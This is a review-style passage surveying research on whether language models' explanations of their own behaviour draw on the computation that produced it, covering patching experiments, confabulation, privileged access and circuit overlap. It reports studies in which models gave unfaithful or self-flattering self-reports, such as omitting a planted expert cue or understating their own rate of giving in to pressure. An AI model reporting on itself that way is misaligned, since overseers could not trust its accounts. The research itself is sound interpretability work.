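# Shared and separate mechanisms for doing a task and describing how it was done in language models

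## What it means for a task and its description to share a mechanism

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. It can carry out a task and also describe how it did so. For example, a model can choose between two hotels given a traveller's wishes and, if the user asks how it chose, may reply that price mattered most and noise second. This reply is a self-report, meaning anything a model says about its own states, dispositions or methods. The task computation is the processing that produced the choice. How the two are connected is an open question. The self-report might draw on the task computation, or it might come from a separate process that has learned what explanations of hotel choices sound like.

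Reading a model's description of how it did a task does not show whether the two share a mechanism. Training text is full of people explaining their choices, so a model could write a sensible explanation without using any information about what happened inside it. People often can't check self-reports in the situations where they would most like to rely on them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, list some of these situations: outputs too long or complicated for a person to follow, behaviour too rare to observe, and reasoning that doesn't appear in the model's output.

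### How a model answers and then explains

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba), and each layer reads the stream and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the newest position into a probability for every possible next token, draws a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

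Most of the computation in a layer handles one position at a time, but attention brings in information from the streams at earlier positions. Attention in layer 20 has access only to what those streams held on entering layer 20, so anything the model computed in deeper layers at those positions can reach layer 20 only through the words the model went on to write.

Suppose the user now asks how the model picked the hotel. The model processes the question at new token positions rather than resuming the earlier computation. It can draw on the visible text of the conversation and the internal states at the earlier positions, but it doesn't have to use those states. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that any model could receive another model's conversation history and continue as if it had been the speaker. If asked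 how it chose the hotel, the second model would explain a choice it hadn't made.

To find out what a reply depends on, researchers have to examine the model's internals. They call a set of components and connections that together cause a behaviour a circuit. Their basic tool for finding one is activation patching, copying an internal state from one run into another to see what changes. For example, suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with Rome. Researchers can rerun the Eiffel Tower prompt and replace the residual stream at the end of the landmark's name, at layer 10 for instance, with the one saved from the Colosseum run. If the model now writes Rome, its answer depended on that state. If it still writes Paris, the answer got its information from somewhere else.

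Models often contain too many components to patch one by one, so researchers often use attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects an output. Many experiments also use adapters, most often of a type called LoRA. An adapter is a small set of added weights that researchers train while the original model stays frozen, so anything the model newly learns is stored in the adapter.

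### Accurate reports and grounded reports

A self-report is accurate if it matches what the model does. Atkinson and colleagues, like many others in this literature, call this "faithfulness". A report is grounded if the state or process it describes caused it. A report can have one property without the other, as the hotel example shows.

| | The report matches the behaviour | The report does not match |
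|---|---|---|
| The state caused the report | Grounded and accurate: price weighs most in the model's choices, and the model says so because it does | Grounded but inaccurate: the stated weight on price rises and falls with the real one but always overshoots |
| The state played no part in the report | Correct confabulator: the model names price because people usually care about price, and happens to be right | Plain confabulation: the model names price, while the order of the list decided the matter |

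Comparing reports with behaviour can distinguish the columns of this table but not the rows. Distinguishing the rows requires changing the state, for instance by making the model give less weight to price, and checking whether the report changes.

A correct confabulator describes its behavior accurately, but through a different mechanism from the one that produced the behavior. The term comes from Atkinson and colleagues, who suggest that some of their models may be examples. These models reported their preferences accurately even though choice and report seemed to rely on different parts of the network. Such reports are accurate only while the model behaves as expected. If it does something unusual, which is when an accurate report would be most useful, it still reports its usual behavior.

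Psychologists have faced the same problem with people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general theories about plausible causes. They argued that even correct answers come from these theories, and are correct because the real cause happens to be a plausible one. They therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, which requires a person to report more accurately than an observer who knows only the general situation. They also acknowledged choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

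Almost fifty years later, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran that kind of test on more ordinary choices. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, which varied in nine attributes, and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the weights that best explained their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. Observers who saw the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy scored 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so the participants knew something the observers could not work out. The two results are probably compatible. Few people think of a stocking's place on a table as a reason for anything, whereas participants choosing homes were attending to attributes such as size and traffic, and the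 experimenters had told them to pay attention to how they chose. If people's self-knowledge varies this much between processes, a single verdict seems unlikely to fit all of language models' self-reports.

### Dispositions, single runs and reasoning written in advance

"I care a lot about price" and "I picked this hotel because it was cheaper" need different evidence. The first describes a standing disposition, a lasting tendency that is stored in the model's weights and present in every conversation. Researchers can measure it over many choices. The second describes a single run, which may have left traces only in the conversation where it happened. A model that usually chooses by price can therefore describe its disposition correctly but wrongly cite price to explain a run in which it took the first hotel listed.

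An experiment's design often determines which kind of report it tests. Atkinson and colleagues train models to choose on behalf of fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine, and then ask for the character's preferences in a separate context window. The model cannot see its earlier choices there, so an accurate report has to come from something in the weights. This is a clean test of dispositions, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can report what it did a moment ago. *Don't Ask* (2026), a paper on what models' numerical self-ratings measure, cites a finding by Kocielnik and colleagues that whether self-reports predict behaviour depends on whether researchers elicit both in the same context.

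Timing also matters, because a post-hoc explanation comes after the answer and can no longer affect it. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. It may be part of the task computation, since the model can use earlier tokens when computing later ones, or it may have no effect on the answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) includes a small exploratory experiment with a version of Qwen. Partway through a chain of thought, the experimenters replaced the model's entire internal state at one layer with the state from another run. Across 397 cases, this made the model mention the other run's candidate answer next 70% of the time, up from never. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of the swapped cases, against 0.3% with no swap.

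### Four routes from task to report

The simplest way for a model to produce a report is reconstruction. The model uses the visible conversation and general knowledge of how such tasks get done to write what a reasonable observer would write, as when a model that has added two numbers by an unusual internal method describes the schoolbook one. If the model is only reconstructing, patching the task computation doesn't change the report as long as the visible text stays the same, but editing the visible text does, even though the original computation is unchanged.

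Training can also produce both a behaviour and its description through separate mechanisms. A model trained on thousands of cautious choices may learn to choose cautiously and, separately, store the fact that it is cautious. Training it on risky choices would probably change both. But if someone disabled only the mechanism behind the cautious choices, the model would still call itself cautious.

Another possibility is that the model produces its report by reading a state left over from the task. While choosing the hotel, the model computes residual streams at every position, and attention lets it use them later. If the report depends on this state, overwriting it after the model has answered should change the report but not the answer, which is already written. Blocking attention to those positions should reduce the report to a guess. A fresh conversation contains no leftover state, so this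 mechanism cannot explain accurate reports there.

Finally, choice and report may use the same representation. Suppose the weights produce a representation of how much price matters whenever hotels come up, and the circuits for choosing and describing both read from it. Changing that representation should then shift both the choice and the report in matching directions, even when the two questions are asked in separate conversations. This is the strict sense in which a task and its description share a mechanism. Overlap alone is a weaker condition, because any two prompts about hotels use some of the same parts, including whatever recognises the word "hotel". Measures of overlap need to control for this.

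A model's explanation may well draw on both shared and separate mechanisms. The model could use a state left over from the task to identify which attribute decided its choice, then fill in the rest from general knowledge. In that case, patching that state would change one sentence of the explanation but not the others.

### Causal bypassing

Researchers can test whether a report depends on a state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes too. But in what is called causal bypassing, the intervention changes both, and its effect on the report does not go through the state. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as risk-seeking. The fine-tuning may have changed the disposition and also stored "I am risk-seeking" as a separate fact, in which case the report would survive even if the disposition vanished.

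The same problem can arise without fine-tuning. A hint in the prompt may influence the model's answer and also appear in its explanation, without either effect causing the other. Adding the activation pattern for "bread" to the residual stream may lead a model to say it is thinking about bread simply because the pattern makes words about bread more likely.

A good experiment therefore needs an intervention that is very unlikely to produce the right report except through the state. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which adds such patterns to Anthropic's Claude models, comes closer to this than most on one measure, whether the model reports that something was added at all. A pattern for text in capital letters has no obvious connection with the idea of tampering. Naming the added concept is much weaker evidence, for the reason shown in the bread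 example. Some people doubt even the evidence from reports of tampering, and the judgement that no other path exists rests on plausibility until someone can alter one state and nothing else.

Training a model on correct self-reports does not solve the problem and can even create it. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to report its own internal signals, such as the activation of a neuron. The reports correlated well with the signals' natural values but poorly with values the researchers set. Presumably the model had learned to predict the signal from something that normally accompanies it. It would have passed an evaluation that used only natural inputs.

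### What counts as introspection

Researchers disagree about which of these reports should be called introspection. Comșa and Shanahan offer a deliberately light definition, under which a report must accurately describe an internal state or mechanism and a causal process must link the two. They apply it to two examples from Google's Gemini models, collected in late 2024. In one, Gemini writes a short poem about elephants and then describes its creative process in six steps. The last step is reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan attribute the description to imitation of human writers and reject it as an example of introspection.

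They accept the other example, in which Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and the model has no direct access to it. At the low setting, Gemini wrote a plain fact about the largest land animals and answered low. At the high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes and quivering scents and answered high. The temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence informed the judgement, so the causal chain from temperature to judgement is complete, even though it runs through text that anyone could read.

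Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this last fact rules out introspection. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now say correctly whether they have a fever, and a causal chain leads from the fever to the statement, but few would call this introspection. The person has not used privileged access, which is a way of learning about oneself that an equally informed outsider cannot match. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the idea with the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while others have to infer it from your face or your words. Song and colleagues say that a model introspects when it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third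 party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

They also tested the temperature reports, on four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. In a second study, models were no more accurate at judging their own sentences than other models were at judging the same sentences, and neither beat chance. Given these results, the temperature reports hardly meet the light definition either, since it also requires accuracy. However, Comșa and Shanahan had offered their examples as conceptual illustrations and left the measurement to others.

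The disagreement is partly about what one wants introspection for. Song and colleagues want it to provide information without the need for an outside evaluator, and privileged access is the right requirement for that purpose. But privileged access is a less direct guide to mechanism. Their definition compares the model with what an outsider can do with the same resources, so a more efficient tool for reading activations could stop a report from counting as introspective even if nothing inside the model changed. A model might also describe its own disposition more accurately than any outsider by recalling a fact stored during training, without using the disposition itself.

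*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) treats privileged access as necessary but insufficient for introspection. Its example is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity exceeds a threshold. The rule would detect tampering reliably and through a direct causal path, but without monitoring the state as a state. Lindsey's definition tries to exclude such cases. According to *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the definition requires that a report be accurate and grounded, that the state's influence on the report stay internal, and that the report arise from a representation of the state itself instead of translating the state directly into words. The temperature example fails the internality requirement because the influence passes through the printed sentence.

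*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of tools that turn a model's activations into sentences, raises a further objection from philosophy of language. It argues that a state can cause a report without the report being about that state. Fire causes smoke, for example, and smoke indicates fire, but smoke can't be mistaken about it. A report can be true or false of a state only if it is about that state.

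Under the stricter definitions, a shared representation is not enough for introspection. If a model's choices and reports both depend on the same stored weight on price, its reports could be grounded and accurate even though the model does not represent that weight as its own. This limitation is acceptable to someone deciding whether to believe the model about price, because the report will still change when the weight does.

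## When a model reconstructs its method from text and general knowledge

A language model can add numbers by one method and describe another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that children learn at school.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

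Lindsey and colleagues traced the sum with an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that lead to a particular output token and how those features influence one another. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as numbers ending in 9. Single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a replacement model whose 30 million features approximate what the original neurons do, and drew the graph from that model. Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so they test it by changing features in the original model and observing the output.

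The graph for 36+59 has two parallel paths. One estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for adding two such numbers, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path is enough by itself, since 92 is wrong and a last digit of 5 also fits 85 and 105. Together they select 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

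A user asked for the sum in one word, and the model answered 95. When the user asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?", the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. Lindsey and colleagues computed the graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the conversational wording had not made the model switch to carrying.

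The explanation is partly right. The model does combine the 6 and the 9 using something like a memorised table, as many people do. But the paths that Lindsey and colleagues describe include nothing that corresponds to the carried 1, and the explanation leaves out the rough estimate.

### Why training separates the skill from the description

Training adjusts a language model's weights to make the next token of the training text more likely. If the text contains "36+59=95", training favours any weights that make 95 likely, whatever the method. Two parallel paths may suit a transformer better than carrying, because the model has a fixed number of layers and carrying requires it to add the ones before the tens.

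Addition also helps a model predict text that never mentions it. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 active in a table of astronomical measurements. An observation began at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model had to predict that this one would end at minute 45. The same feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helps the model predict the year 1995. When they swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998. A model learns to add from documents like these, even though they don't describe adding.

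People who explain how they added two numbers usually describe carrying, so a model that has learned to continue such explanations will describe carrying too. People don't write that they got 95 by combining an estimate near 92 with a final digit of 5. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition by simulating the explanations in its training data, while learning to add through whatever circuits training produces. Next-token prediction doesn't compare the model's explanation with its computation. Later training on human ratings probably doesn't help much either, since raters can judge whether an explanation makes sense but not whether it matches the activations.

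### What the addition case leaves open

The attribution graph covers only how the model produced the token 95, so it is good evidence that the model's explanation is inaccurate but much weaker evidence about where that explanation came from. The model might have written "6+9=15" from the visible numbers alone, or the state left over from the last-digit path might have contributed. Overwriting that state after the model had answered would help show whether it did.

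This example also covers only one sum in one model, and the researchers say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. Arithmetic may be an especially bad case for self-reports, because the schoolbook explanation is so common in text that a model can repeat it with hardly any other information. The same paper describes a self-report that does depend on an internal state. Claude 3.5 Haiku tends by default to say that it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress this tendency. When the researchers activated those features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model stopped saying it couldn't answer and named a sport at random.

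### Whether models predict themselves better than others can

Tracing circuits is slow, so many researchers look for reconstruction without examining the model's internals. They test for privileged access by checking whether a model describes itself better than a different model with the same information can describe it. A model that only reconstructs its method should do no better.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported the main early positive result with this test in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about properties of their own hypothetical answers and didn't allow any chain of thought. For example, what would be the second character of your response if you were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount"? A model that would write "Fuji" should say "u". They asked for a property of the answer because a model could produce the answer itself just by responding to the prompt inside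 the question.

Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour only about as accurately as always guessing the most common reply would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. On tasks that neither had seen in training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the general ability of either model can't explain the advantage. When the researchers varied the number of examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000, so more data didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had a self-prediction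 advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

Researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where the training had altered GPT-4o's answers, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about its earlier self, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often.

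Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with early layers working out the answer ("Fuji") and later layers extracting the requested property, such as its second letter ("u"). This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, since a model can hardly compose a whole review before producing its first token. They could not beat the guessing baseline when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a challenge from the user would sway their own answers. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

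If self-simulation is the right explanation, the task and the report do share machinery, because the same circuits produce the answer in both cases. But this would not have helped the model describe how it added 36 and 59. A model that computes the sum internally can report that the result is odd or that its second digit is 5, but computing the sum does not give it information about the two paths that produced it.

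### The similarity objection

A model could be the best predictor of itself simply because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed their study, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, around this problem. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including pairs that differ only in the random seed used for training.

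For each model they measured a preference between two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

A positive ΔDirect means that the model is more likely to write sentence 1. ΔMeta compares the probabilities of the model's two possible replies to a question about the sentences, such as which is better English. If models can introspect on their grammar, model A's ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches the ΔDirect of a very similar model.

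Song and colleagues analysed the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed enough to make the test informative. Even within a single model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25. The measures matched somewhat better between similar models, but after controlling for similarity, they matched no better when both came from the same model. In a second experiment, models judged which of two words better continued a text, and the result was the same. Some of these texts were random strings of words with no right answer, which left the most room for a model's own quirks to show. Song and colleagues conclude that models judge sentences using real knowledge, but that it is distinct from the knowledge they use to produce them.

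Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues found a self-advantage because they fine-tuned their models for the task and did not control for similarity between models. The two studies conflict less than their titles imply, since Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before training, and Song and colleagues tested only models without such training. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than other models do and attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions, but he doesn't think the results show explicit awareness of their own processing.

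The similarity control is a fair test of privileged access but a weaker test of mechanism. If model A answers questions about itself by simulating itself, a very similar model doing the same would run almost the same computation, so A's reports would fit that model almost as well as they fit A. The lack of a same-model effect therefore doesn't show that A's reports are unrelated to A's processing. The low correlation within each model is stronger evidence of this, because self-simulation should have made it high.

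### Broader tests of self-knowledge

Later studies cover behaviour that matters more than the second letter of a word. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the replies with measured rates across nine evaluations. When the models were given only a description of the situation, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves gave a higher correlation, 0.35.

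Each model's predictions fitted its own behaviour (0.27) hardly better than that of other models (0.25), and the frontier models showed no detectable improvement. This is the expected pattern if models reconstruct their behaviour from a general idea of how AI systems act. Asking in the second person did make the replies more flattering. Where a high rate would be harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate as 0.15 lower than a generic agent's.

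Blandfort and Pawar offer a plausible reason why Binder and colleagues succeeded where they did not. A model computes its answer to a single short prompt in one pass through its layers, so fine-tuning can connect a report to that computation. But no single pass contains the rate at which the model would give in to pressure across hundreds of conversations.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested models' reports about causes by training them to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their response. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but only 1 in 30 after the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Training improved such predictions considerably. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, neither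 model predicted changes in its own responses better than the other model did. This agrees with Binder's result on hints, although Karvonen and colleagues note that another group did find a self-advantage there. So far, models seem better placed to predict their own responses than to identify what caused them.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models make judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. A second model then predicted the first one's answer about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. They scored the explanations by the share of the possible improvement that they delivered:

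gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain was between 11% and 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues see this as a sign of privileged access. Similarity could again be the reason, since a model's explanations and judgements may express the same habits without either drawing on the other. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

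### Two objections to tests of introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* challenges other positive results, partly because models can pass many supposed tests of introspection just by reading the input. For instance, Ji-An and colleagues scored sentences by a model's internal activations, labelled the sentences by score, and asked the model to label new ones from examples. The scores came from a classifier trained to separate ethical from unethical actions, so a model could get the labels right by judging whether the actions were ethical. *Can LLMs Introspect?* repeated the experiment with a classifier trained on shuffled labels, which picks out an arbitrary direction in the activations. Accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

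Its second case concerns conflicts between what a model has memorised and what the prompt claims, for example that Rome is the capital of France. Models had appeared able to report which of the two was stronger inside them, choosing correctly among three options 42% to 54% of the time. A simple classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them, scored 50% to 57%.

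*In-Context Neurofeedback* supports the empirical objection with a different experiment. Ji-An and colleagues had also reported that models could control their internal scores, but their models were free to write sentences that naturally scored high. *In-Context Neurofeedback* made four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and told them only the score. In the main example, the score measured how positive the internal state was, and it rose whether the feedback rewarded positivity, punished it or was random. Across models and datasets, any real control was small and inconsistent.

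When researchers add a concept directly to a model's activations, as in Lindsey's experiments, the model can't infer the answer from the text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* examines what the model detects in these cases. It used open models because Lindsey's Claude models weren't accessible, and it added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept while its activations were left alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When they were given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. These two models seem to detect that something is odd but can't tell what it is.

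The paper's objection in principle is that privileged access isn't sufficient for introspection. Even judging whether a review is positive uses a model's hidden states, so the paper also requires second-order computation, in which a model represents one of its own states as a state. It compares this to a program that can get descriptions of the values in its memory, rather than just using them as an ordinary program does. Binder's self-simulation doesn't meet this standard, because a model that has internally produced "Fuji" finds the second letter the same way it would for any other word. The paper has no direct test for second-order computation, but it suggests some signs, such as a feature for abnormal processing that responds to many kinds of abnormality and that the model also uses elsewhere, for example to hedge its answers.

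The empirical objection has at least a partial answer. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, researchers set a neuron to a random value during training and taught the model to report that value, which it could not infer from the text. The model's reports then tracked the neuron's value much more closely than they did after ordinary fine-tuning, although the ability didn't extend to neurons outside the training set. The paper concedes that its models translate a state directly into a report, so it doesn't answer the objection of principle.

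### Causes that behaviour cannot reveal

Suppose a model picks the first hotel on a list, which is also the cheapest, and says that it chose by price. To check whether position mattered, researchers move the hotel down the list, and the model picks it again. This result doesn't show whether position influenced the first choice. The model may have been right to leave position out of its explanation because it never played a part. But position may have contributed the first time even if price alone was enough to produce the same choice again, in which case the explanation left out something the model had used.

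Backup causes of this kind occur in language models. Lindsey and colleagues find that when Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it uses a two-step route through Texas alongside a shortcut. The same ambiguity affects tests with hints. Karvonen and colleagues ask a model whether its answer would change without the hint. If the model would have given the hinted answer anyway, the correct reply is no, even if it took its answer straight from the hint. They define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that prompt edits can test, and explicitly not as a claim about internal computation.

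In the addition case, a model's behaviour is almost no help in identifying its method, since every correct method gives 95 for 36 + 59. Even a wrong answer might not help, because a model would answer 85 if it failed to carry the 1 or if its rough estimate was a little too low.

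## How shared mechanisms are tested and what can imitate them

Behaviour rarely reveals which method a model used, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether its explanation draws on the computation that produced the answer. They usually present one of three kinds of evidence: that the same components matter to both the answer and the explanation, that copying a state from the answering run into the explaining run changes the explanation, or that the cause of the answer can be decoded from the model's activations while it explains itself. Either a shared mechanism or two separate mechanisms in one network could produce any of these results, so each kind of evidence needs its own control.

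### A cause that explanations leave out

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applied all three tests in a setting where the cause of the answer was clear. The models answered multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. A cue preceded each question: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. Without the cue, the models chose that option about 22% of the time. Across 2,116 questions, the cue raised this rate by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B.

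The models then completed the text "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Their explanations attributed the answer to the expert in 1.75% of cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.43% for Llama-3.2-3B and 6.43% for Qwen3-8B. Eftekharizadeh checked the detected mentions by hand and searched the remaining explanations for missed ones, so detection errors are unlikely to explain the low rates.

These explanations are clearly inaccurate, but that doesn't show how the models produced them. The transcript would look the same whether the explaining run never used the cue or used it without naming it, for instance by searching harder for arguments in favour of the expert's option.

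Oddly, Qwen3-8B also mentioned the expert more often when it had not followed the cue (16.7% of explanations) than when it had (3.1%). The experiment always supplied X as the answer to explain, so in the first group the model was explaining an answer it hadn't given. Supplying the answer is still useful because it keeps the answer fixed, so any intervention on the explaining run can change only the explanation.

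### Components that matter to both tasks

Researchers look for shared components by patching or removing one component at a time and recording how much the answer changes. They do the same for the explanation, then compare the two sets of effects. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, built a measure of faithfulness this way. They patched the internal state at each token and layer to map the effects on the answer and on the explanation. Their score is the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is high when the same places matter most in both. On a commonsense benchmark, Google's chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 39 out of 100, and the untuned version scored 18. Atkinson and colleagues compare attribution scores for choices and self-reports, and *Introspective Coupling* (2026) correlates the effects of patching on behaviour with its effects on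 explanations.

The maps could also be similar because some components matter to almost everything a model writes, and any two prompts about the same subject, such as hotels, share even more. To interpret a score like the one Yeo and colleagues use, it would help to know how similar the maps are for an answer and some other text about the same question, such as a summary of it.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, answering science questions and working out which of two people in a sentence received an object. The circuits consisted of whole attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, and whole MLP blocks, which do the rest of a layer's computation. For each task, they kept the components that ranked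 in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

They measured the overlap between two circuits A and B with the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = number of components in both circuits / number of components in either circuit

The index averaged 0.56 across pairs of different tasks. Two equal-sized circuits with that index would share about 72% of their components. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, which contains no information about any task.

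So a 70% overlap between the components a model uses to make choices and those it uses to report on them may be about the same as the overlap between addition and science questions. The right comparison depends on the claim. For a model that chooses hotels and reports how much it values price, a good baseline is a question about how much a typical traveller values price, which has the same subject and vocabulary but doesn't ask the model about itself. If the choice shares just as many components with this question, the overlap isn't evidence of a connection between the choice and the self-report.

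Some studies already include a baseline of this sort. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. On average, the two kinds of prompt shared 73% of one type of attention head. This overlap is informative because unrelated tasks often used different heads.

### How the unit of analysis changes the result

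Li and Subramani got very different results when they used individual MLP neurons, rather than whole components, as the units. Circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. Removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons. But these circuits varied so much between examples of the same task that they hardly described the task. Only 3.9% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit belonged to the set that recurred in at least half of the examples, compared with 88.6% for whole components.

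Changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Two methods applied to the same task and model produced component circuits with an average Jaccard index of only 0.23.

Another option is to compare the connections between components. Two tasks could use the same attention head but send its output to different places, much as two bus routes can use the same station. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found circuits of connections for language and arithmetic tasks in five models. They also tested whether one task's circuit could do another task's work. For this they ran the model on task A, kept the connections in task B's circuit as they were, and replaced all the others with values from a run on an altered input that has a different answer. The score is

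F(A, B) = (m_patched − m_altered) / (m_normal − m_altered)

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. A score of 1 means that B's circuit restores A's normal performance, and 0 means that it restores none of it.

Language and arithmetic circuits were largely separate on both measures. The model used similar circuits for sums written in digits and in words, so vocabulary can't explain the separation. It used different circuits to calculate an arithmetic expression and to spell out the same expression. Since two operations on the same input can use different circuits, there is reason not to assume that a model explains a sum with the circuit that computed it. But spelling out an expression is different from explaining a method, and Kisako and colleagues measured only the first token of each reply.

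Their results are compatible with the high overlap that Li and Subramani found, since shared components can belong to different pathways. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about single attention heads, which may respond to different facts in each task that uses them and affect later components differently.

The cue experiment shows how weak evidence from components can be. In early tests with a more explicit cue, the 24 most important of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as a random set of the same kinds of components from the same layers. For the explanation, the ratio was 2.42, but it fell to 1.85 on a separate set of questions, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. The effect was also small compared with its variation.

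### Moving a state from the answer to the explanation

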